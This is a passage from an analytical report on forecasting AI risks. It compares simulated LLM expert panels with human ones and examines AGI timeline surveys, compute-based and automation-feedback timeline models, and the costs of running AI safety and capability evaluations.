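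SaferAI's ransomware study allows a more detailed comparison, because two teams have simulated its panel of nine experts. (The teams overlap, since Fritz is an author of both papers.) Murray and colleagues used five personas of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single round, having found that a second round made little difference. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with two rounds. Both teams found that the simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities, such as the chance of completing one step of an attack. They did worse on open-ended quantities. For the most capable AI system in the study, the final medians in Lorenz and Fritz's comparison were:

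| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The estimate from one language model's panel was 19 times that of the other model's panel because of two seemingly modest disagreements about multipliers. Both panels' rationales covered the same limits on crime, such as law enforcement and market saturation, so an analyst could not have explained the gap by reading them.

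Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred in the other direction. Murray and colleagues found that it often gave much lower figures for quantities than the human experts did. Its estimate of total risk was also lower, and the gap grew with the assumed capability of the AI system. Its ranges were narrower too, especially at high capability. The narrow ranges fit the pattern of overconfidence, but the low estimates seem to be a trait of particular models, since Claude Opus 4.1 erred far in the opposite direction.

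Some of the agreement on probabilities may be due to the format, since a probability can't exceed 100% and everyone started from the same figure for a world without AI. Evaluation costs depend on hours of work, numbers of attempts and hourly pay, which have no such ceiling. Simulated panels have been least dependable at forecasting quantities of this kind.

In one case the rerun exposed a badly worded question. The experts had to estimate the average ransom, and their worksheet gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The multiplication was missing from Claude Opus 4.1's rationales and appeared only in the longer record of its intermediate reasoning. The fifth Claude Opus 4.1 expert began at $575,000, then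 cut its estimate to $275,000 after reading the mediator's summary, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom," so simulated panels can evidently reproduce group pressure as well as expertise. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated experts began within 6% of $550,000.

The remaining study had asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then added measurements from after 2018 to GPT-5.1's briefing, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%, though nobody knows whether the lower figures are more accurate. A human panel would have needed a new study to update its estimates this way.

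### How language models do on questions that resolve

Forecasting tournaments offer a more direct test, because the answers eventually become known. On ForecastBench, AI systems and superforecasters give probabilities for future events. Software generates some of the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

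By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent evidence and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute acknowledges that it last questioned its superforecasters in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

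Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an obvious interest here, objects to that comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows they do better in teams. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The copier line*, an outside analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), supports the second point. It covers the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters. Parity on these questions therefore partly means that both sides stayed near the price, but an elicitation usually concerns a quantity that has no market price to copy.

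Metaculus runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), posted on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A team of the ten best bots lost to a team of ten professionals by 8.9 to 20 points per question in four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 1.25 points in spring 2026, and by 0.26 points that summer. The summer gap was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be as much as about 6 points better. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

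A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points. This suggests that pooling every available model is a mistake, and it is a reason to test simulated experts before combining them, as Cooke's classical model does with human experts.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems took second and fifth place. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, nevertheless compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

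These results mostly concern short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. The results also provide little evidence about quantiles, which the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add in autumn 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. Risk models consist largely of conditional questions, such as how many attackers there would be if an AI system could solve a given task, so language models' success on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can supply a risk model's estimates.

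### Shared errors, leaked answers and successors

Giving one model several personas adds little diversity to its forecasts. On the ransomware questions, two personas of the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Diversity matters because averaging reduces only the errors that experts don't share. Averaging five experts cuts the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors correlate at 0.8. An analyst should therefore use models from several developers, count all the personas of one model as a single expert, and judge uncertainty from the first round, since agreement in the final round comes largely from the procedure.

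A second objection is that the training data may contain the answers. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage and distinguish it from feature leakage, in which the inputs include information from after the forecast date, such as a later news article. Both make tests on past events suspect, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers that claim superforecaster-level accuracy from such tests. Live tournaments avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

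Lorenz and Fritz give fairly good evidence that their own results don't come mainly from memorized scores. Two of their three benchmarks came out after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. For the third, Cybench, they asked the models to recall each agent's score without any other information, and the errors were 2.7 to 4.2 times as large as in the main test. When they kept only the agents whose scores were published after the cutoffs, the errors rose slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.1. With only 11 and 8 agents left, that test could have missed a moderate effect, but memory can't explain most of the accuracy.

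There is less evidence on whether a language model can forecast its own successors. Its training data covers only earlier systems and may be old. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, over a year before Lorenz and Fritz published their results. An analyst can put recent scores in the briefing, but this may not be enough. On CyberGym, the panels had every other agent's score, and their forecasts were still furthest off when the hidden agent had outperformed all the others. That is a single benchmark, and no published study seems to have tested models' forecasts of their successors directly. A model might also be biased towards its own developer and, for instance, underestimate the cost of testing its next system. This is speculation so far, but using rival developers' models would be an easy precaution.

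Analysts could test forecasts about successor models by asking several language models calibration questions about each major release before it happens. They could ask a hundred questions, which is enough for Cooke's calibration formula to work well if the questions cover many separate releases.

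## Forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive

An analyst can ask forecasters when an AI capability will arrive, or ask about the quantities that determine the date, such as spending on computing, and calculate the date from their answers. The two methods can give very different dates even when the same people answer both sets of questions.

### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) monthly, and it plans to run the panel for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how they recruited its 339 experts. To find people a policymaker would be likely to consult, they drew up lists of highly cited AI researchers, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. They also invited 67 superforecasters and surveyed members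 of the public.

Most of the experts on the lists did not take part. About 3% of the industry professionals (57 of 1,640) completed a survey, compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the respondents resembled the original lists, and the main results did not change. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers can observe. If the engineers who ignored the invitation expect faster progress than those who accepted it, the panel's dates will be too late.

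LEAP pays its panellists partly based on accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The questions come with background information and, where possible, a historical figure. IDEA's organisers would hold such figures back until the second round, and one LEAP question illustrates the risk of giving them earlier. Panellists read that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the source put the starting figure at about 4%, and nobody knows what the panel would have forecast had it seen that figure.

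The most recent forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the post instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so anyone reusing the dates should check the wording that panellists saw.

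The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The ninth wave, in May and June, covered catastrophes and other harms, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains no new AGI dates.

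Headlines are likely to quote 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does arrive this century, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. That chance rises to 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of separate answers, but the correction is too large to ignore.

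The question also asks when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be years after it does. Using the panel's agreement is reasonable when no measurement can settle the question, but the resulting forecasts are easy to misreport. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. After outside criticism, the institute reworded this, because panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Someone who is certain that rapid progress is coming could still answer 23% if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it.

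### Uncertainty and disagreement

Murphy and colleagues also asked how much of the spread in the forecasts came from experts who were unsure and how much from experts who disagreed. Across the questions in the first three waves that let people express uncertainty, the split was 49% to 51%. The standard way to make such a split is

total variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

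Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast and the variance between their centres are both 100, so the total variance is 200 and the pooled standard deviation is about 14 years. If a discussion moved both experts to 2050 without making either more certain, the pooled standard deviation would fall only to ten years. With LEAP's split, settling every disagreement on the panel would narrow the pooled forecasts by about 30%. Most of the width would remain because each expert is uncertain.

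The published split doesn't cover the AGI date, which the institute didn't report until later. The quartiles of 2039 and 2065 appear to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty. If so, the panel's full spread is wider than those 26 years, because it also includes disagreement among the experts.

### The AI Impacts dates

AI Impacts has now asked its question about machines outperforming people at every task in four surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026:

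| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date for the full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2116 in the 2023 survey to 2098, but it is still 56 years later than the other date. The effect of wording described earlier therefore appears in a fourth survey.

The group emailed 19,874 people who had published at the six AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less at such venues than they used to. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, so the forecast of 2042 predates the models of 2025 and 2026.

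AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so some of the movement could come from a change in who answered. LEAP can rule this out by following individuals. Among the 264 people who took both the first and eighth waves, experts and superforecasters both moved slightly, on average, in the same direction as the AI Impacts surveys. They rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

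Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates. They argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but it does so only a little, because the people who answer surveys, trade in markets and build models read about the same new AI systems at the same time. Their forecasts would move together whether or not they were overreacting.

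LEAP's experts gave a median date eight years later than the AI Impacts date, even with the condition that AGI arrives this century. Their date should have been earlier, because LEAP's definition is easier to meet and LEAP asked more than a year later, after further progress. The definition leaves out physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks and allows a system to cost five times as much as a person. Waiting for the panel to agree may account for some of the difference. The way the answers were combined may account for more, since AI Impacts averaged whole curves and LEAP took the median of individual answers. The economists and policy staff on LEAP's panel are a less likely cause, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the types of expert.

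### From computing power to a date

A compute-based model replaces the question "when?" with several narrower ones. It starts from the observation that AI systems improve when developers train them with more computation. The amount available for the largest training run in year *t* is

*E*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × *H*(*t*) × *A*(*t*),

where *S* is the money spent on the run, *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is how much more developers get out of each operation than they do today, thanks to better algorithms. Forecasters call *E* effective compute. The capability arrives in the first year when *E* reaches the required amount, *R*.

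Growth rates are easiest to handle in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, because then they add up. If *g*ₛ, *g*ₕ and *g*ₐ are the growth rates of the three drivers and *E*₀ is today's effective compute, then

years to arrival = log₁₀(*R*/*E*₀) / (*g*ₛ + *g*ₕ + *g*ₐ).

Experts can use past trends to forecast spending, hardware and algorithms, but they have no such trends for the amount of computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate this amount in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". One of her six anchors was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that is 10²⁴ operations before any adjustments. Another anchor was all the computation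 performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra divided her probability among the anchors and got a median of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The highest and lowest of these anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, that gap alone shifts the forecast by about 24 years. Careful estimates of chip prices can't make up for this much uncertainty about how much compute is required.

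Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, published a model called the Direct Approach in May 2023. Roughly, the model estimates how much computation a system would need before its long pieces of work, such as a scientific paper, were indistinguishable from a person's. It bases this estimate on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used in training and how well a language model predicts text. The estimate is therefore an extrapolation from real AI systems instead of a comparison with animals. But it assumes that the scaling laws will hold far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them, and that a system that imitates human text well enough can also do the work.

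### What happened when forecasters supplied the inputs

Epoch set its default inputs by extending past trends. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of them with forecasts from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had taken part over four months in 2022. The results were:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
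|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34%–91% | 6%–11% | 6%–20% |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Hadshar found that the superforecasters' estimates of spending growth delayed the date most, closely followed by their estimates of algorithmic progress. Their range for spending growth doesn't overlap with Epoch's. At 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, $35 million in 2024 grows to about $530 million in 2050. At 34% a year, the bottom of Epoch's range, $60 million in 2023 passes $530 million in seven and a half years.

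Spending and algorithmic progress both matter, but it is less certain which matters more. If the required amount is a million times today's effective compute, hardware improves by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and growth is near the middle of Epoch's ranges, 0.2 for spending and 0.4 for algorithms, the formula gives 8.6 years. Cutting spending growth to the superforecasters' 0.04 gives 11.1 years, while cutting algorithmic progress to their 0.15 gives 13.3. Making both cuts gives 20.7 years. Algorithms matter more in this simple version, so Hadshar's ranking must depend on details of Epoch's full model. Her post also lists a second range for Epoch's default on algorithms, 0.35 to 0.75.

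The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch drew on research that the forecasters had not seen. The forecasters' written reasons for expecting low spending were sensible at the time. One team noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, another that technology companies were cutting spending, and several that developers might run out of text to train on. The question about algorithms was also a poor match for the input, because it was about the efficiency of training image classifiers. That efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. The superforecasters' whole range lies below that trend, apparently because many of them expected such fast progress to slow.

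The tournament also allows a rare comparison between forecasters' direct estimates and the results of a model run on their inputs. In a follow-up survey, the forecasters estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070. Transformative AI was defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The median estimate was 3.75% for superforecasters and 16% for experts. Epoch's model gave 53% and 65% when run on the same groups' inputs.

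Some of this gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. An AI system could do most human work for years before the world economy grew by 15% in a single year. The forecasters may also have rejected the model's premise that enough computation is sufficient. Either position would be coherent, but the direct answers show signs of being improvised. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later took the follow-up survey had put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 2.75%, which is lower than their later figure for 2070 even though it allowed thirty more years. People find it hard to distinguish 3% from 6%, and few of the forecasters had reason to think about the question for long. Neither the direct forecast nor the model-based one should be preferred by default.

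### A model in which AI speeds up AI research

Epoch's drivers grow at rates that the user chooses. In the AI Futures Model, progress in AI also feeds back into the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released the model at the end of that year. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simulated feedback works roughly like this:

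1. More chips and better algorithms raise effective compute.
2. With more effective compute, AI systems can do a larger share of the coding, so the company gets more research software written.
3. Researchers run more experiments. Later, AI systems also get better at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste.
4. Algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute faster still.

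Faster coding alone cannot speed up this loop very much. If researchers spend half their time on code, making the coding 20 times faster makes their research only 1.9 times faster, since the other half takes as long as before. The forecasts for what happens after the Automated Coder therefore depend heavily on research taste, which is much harder to measure.

The inputs come from the group's own members, mainly Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and since the latest update also Brendan Halstead. Each sets their own parameters and then adjusts the model's output by judgement. This resembles a small expert elicitation but lacks the safeguards, since the experts built the model themselves, they talk to one another constantly, and nobody has scored them on calibration questions.

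In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and new models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so his impression of one model moved his date by nearly as much as some of the measured data could have.

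### The shape of the curve

A year of human work is about 2,000 hours. The longest 80% time horizon that METR had published by 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, so an AI system would need 10.4 more doublings. At a steady four months each, they would take three and a half years and end in the autumn of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, largely because he expected the doublings themselves to get shorter. The model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A simplified calculation shows how much work such a parameter does:

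| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Months to a one-year horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 | mid-2028 |
| The same length | 42 | autumn 2029 |
| 10% longer | 68 | end of 2031 |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings would take 4/0.1, or 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite in the summer of 2029. An infinite horizon could make sense, since a system that could do every task a person can would have no upper limit on task length. But the formula will therefore produce a near date for almost any requirement, however demanding.

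A researcher at METR, whose measurements the model relied on, objected to this dependence in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He wrote that the growth factor alone could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate the factor precisely, and thought that direct estimates of "uplift", how much AI speeds up the people using it, would give much narrower ranges. His own model has fewer parts and does not separate research taste from software engineering. One reader called its confidence in near-complete automation before 2040 implausible and questioned whether uplift would narrow the range, but the two later agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

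The AI Futures Project largely accepted the criticism. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, it called the weaknesses of time horizons huge and conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Its model now combines three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, with the most weight on uplift.

The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians are that AI currently makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

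| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| It corresponds to a 32-fold speed-up | 25 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Coding is already 4 times as fast | 13 |
| Coding is only 1.2 times as fast | 33 |
| Coding is only 1.04 times as fast | 44 |

The requirement, which was the main unknown in the earlier models, now hardly matters. Most of the uncertainty is about today's uplift. This is an improvement because a company could measure that uplift with a good experiment, unlike the shape of a future curve.

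Nobody has measured it well yet. The 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The fourfold figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees. An earlier survey there had given 1.25, and the rise within seven months is the main evidence for a fast doubling time. But the earlier number was a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. The group argues that employees' tendency to exaggerate would affect the growth rate only if that tendency had also grown. That is right about a constant exaggeration, but it doesn't address the differences between the surveys in who responded and which average was used.

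All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, already knowing roughly what they believed. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Some inputs also left a lot of room for judgement. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth.

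The update also changed the feedback loop so that a discovery about algorithms helps only after the company has trained a new model with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. LEAP's panellists were not told to assume this. The gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes partly from different assumptions and partly from different milestones, since a company could replace its programmers long before AI systems could outperform lawyers and accountants.

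The members don't fully trust their own model. With Halstead's parameters, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of. Lifland also lengthens his timelines to allow for unknown errors. He did the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast.

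### How a doubling time becomes a date

When the doubling time is constant, the time until a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

A 16-hour horizon must double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Forecasters disagree about how long each doubling will take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024, while the longer record since 2019 suggests six or seven months. The table applies this range to three targets, including the earlier example of a usable target question, a one-week horizon at 80% success. The starting point for that target is the 3.1-hour horizon METR published for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

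| Doubling time | 16 to 167 hours | 3.1 to 40 hours (80% success) | 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 11 months | 21 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 15 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 26 months | 49 months |

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more for distant targets than for near ones. The gap between the fastest and slowest rows is 14 months for a month of work and 28 months for a year of work. If METR's figure for the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling, which is three to seven months, whatever the target. Better measurement of today's systems therefore helps most with near targets. For distant ones, the experts' time is better spent on whether the trend will last.

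The resulting distribution also has a longer tail on the late side, even before the analyst adds any chance that progress stalls. If an expert's estimate of the doubling time has a 90% range of 3 to 7 months and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median doubling time is 4.6 months. The month-long horizon then arrives after a median of 15.5 months, with a 90% range of 10 to 24 months.

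LEAP's eighth wave asked experts directly about the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success. Panellists knew that the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the same panel gave 8-hour tasks an even chance only by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so this implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and gave 8-hour tasks an even chance by 2028, which implied a milder slowdown, to a doubling time of between 10 and 20 months.

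The experts may have answered the first question by extending a trend and the second by asking themselves how impressive a full day's unaided work sounded. This seems more likely than that they really expect progress to slow that abruptly at the start of 2027, though some may have had reasons to expect it, such as a shortage of chips or of long tasks to train on. An analyst who collects only dates will not notice the discrepancy between the two answers.

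## What AI safety evaluations cost now

Published prices for a safety evaluation range from about $50 to $1.9 million, and human labor accounts for most of the difference. A forecaster also needs to know which costs recur with each new model and which an evaluator can spread over several years.

| Part of the cost | What the money buys | When the evaluator pays again |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Specialists who write and test the tasks | When models outgrow the tasks or the answers leak |
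| Running the system | Computing, usually at the developer's list price | With every model |
| Repeating runs | More attempts at the same tasks | With every model |
| Grading | AI or human reviewers | With every model |
| Human baselines | Skilled people's time | When the tasks change |
| Uplift trials | Volunteers, a laboratory and supervisors | With every model or group of models |
| Specialist staff | Salaries | Every year |
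| Secure facilities and access | Isolated networks, protected rooms, legal agreements | Partly every year, partly with every model |

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system's help with people who don't.

Most public cost figures cover only running the system, and they come mainly from general capability benchmarks, which measure skills such as coding or web browsing. They are a useful starting point because safety tests use similar software, but they leave out the most expensive human work.

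### Running a system through a benchmark

The fullest public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser). According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), HAL's organisers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt at a task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, priced a slightly later set of HAL results at about $46,000 for 242 passes, where one pass takes one agent through every task in a benchmark. The median pass cost $22 for a set of airline customer-service tasks and $276 for a set of 300 web tasks.

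One agent can cost far more to evaluate than another without scoring higher. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, one agent cost about $2,830 and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. On the web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

Part of this spread comes from the price of the model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at April 2025 prices and $1.57 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic that found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks, and attributes the spread to the choice of scaffold. A safety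 test should find out what a model can do with good tools, so evaluators usually have to pay to try several scaffolds instead of picking the cheapest.

HAL's organisers generally ran each combination of agent and benchmark once. Hugging Face calculates that running each one eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Nobody has paid for the repeats, but a single run can't show which tasks an agent solves reliably. On a customer-service test called τ-bench, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed in all eight attempts at a task. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt, the second figure would have been below 2%. So agents solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

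Grading an AI agent's work can cost more than running the agent. Running one agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $8,000 in fees. Grading with a cheap AI model adds $1,320. By Hugging Face's figures, grading with OpenAI's more expensive o1 model would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for all 20. Human reviewers still have to check that automatic grading works. For example, under the original rules for τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them.

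### Running a safety test

The computing bill for a safety test can be very small. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents that help with everyday tasks, used about 1,000 runs per agent, averaging 20 turns each. It estimates the cost at $50 to $500 per agent and $1,500 in total for seven agents. These estimates are rough, since the prices and token counts it lists give a total of about $2,400 (tokens are the word fragments by which developers measure and bill text). With either total, the average run cost well under a dollar.

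Tests of hacking skill cost more because the agent works for longer. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from runs with unusually high limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per run and paid less than $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

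Those prices are affordable until an evaluator multiplies them by many tasks and repeats. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, at $10 an attempt, would cost $7,800 per model. Rare failures cost more to find. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $10 a run, testing a single situation this way would cost $30,000.

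Lowering the token limit saves money but makes models look less capable, since longer tasks need more tokens. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI paper, reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

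Irregular proposes choosing a limit by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high because short runs rarely succeed. As the limit increases, it falls, then rises again as money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators find the lowest point to avoid overspending. That is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but tests for dangerous skills should sometimes continue past that point because a determined attacker might keep paying.

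### Paying people

Task design is expensive when the tasks require rare knowledge. METR (2026) estimates the cost of two biology benchmarks at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the evaluation company EquiStamp had received a request to build a harder cyber benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Hackers and governments buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so buying 20 for a benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million.

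An evaluator can reuse a benchmark on new models, but often only for a short time. METR notes that AI systems seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months. A $2.9 million benchmark costs about $1 million a year if it stays useful for three years, but nearly $4 million a year if it lasts nine months.

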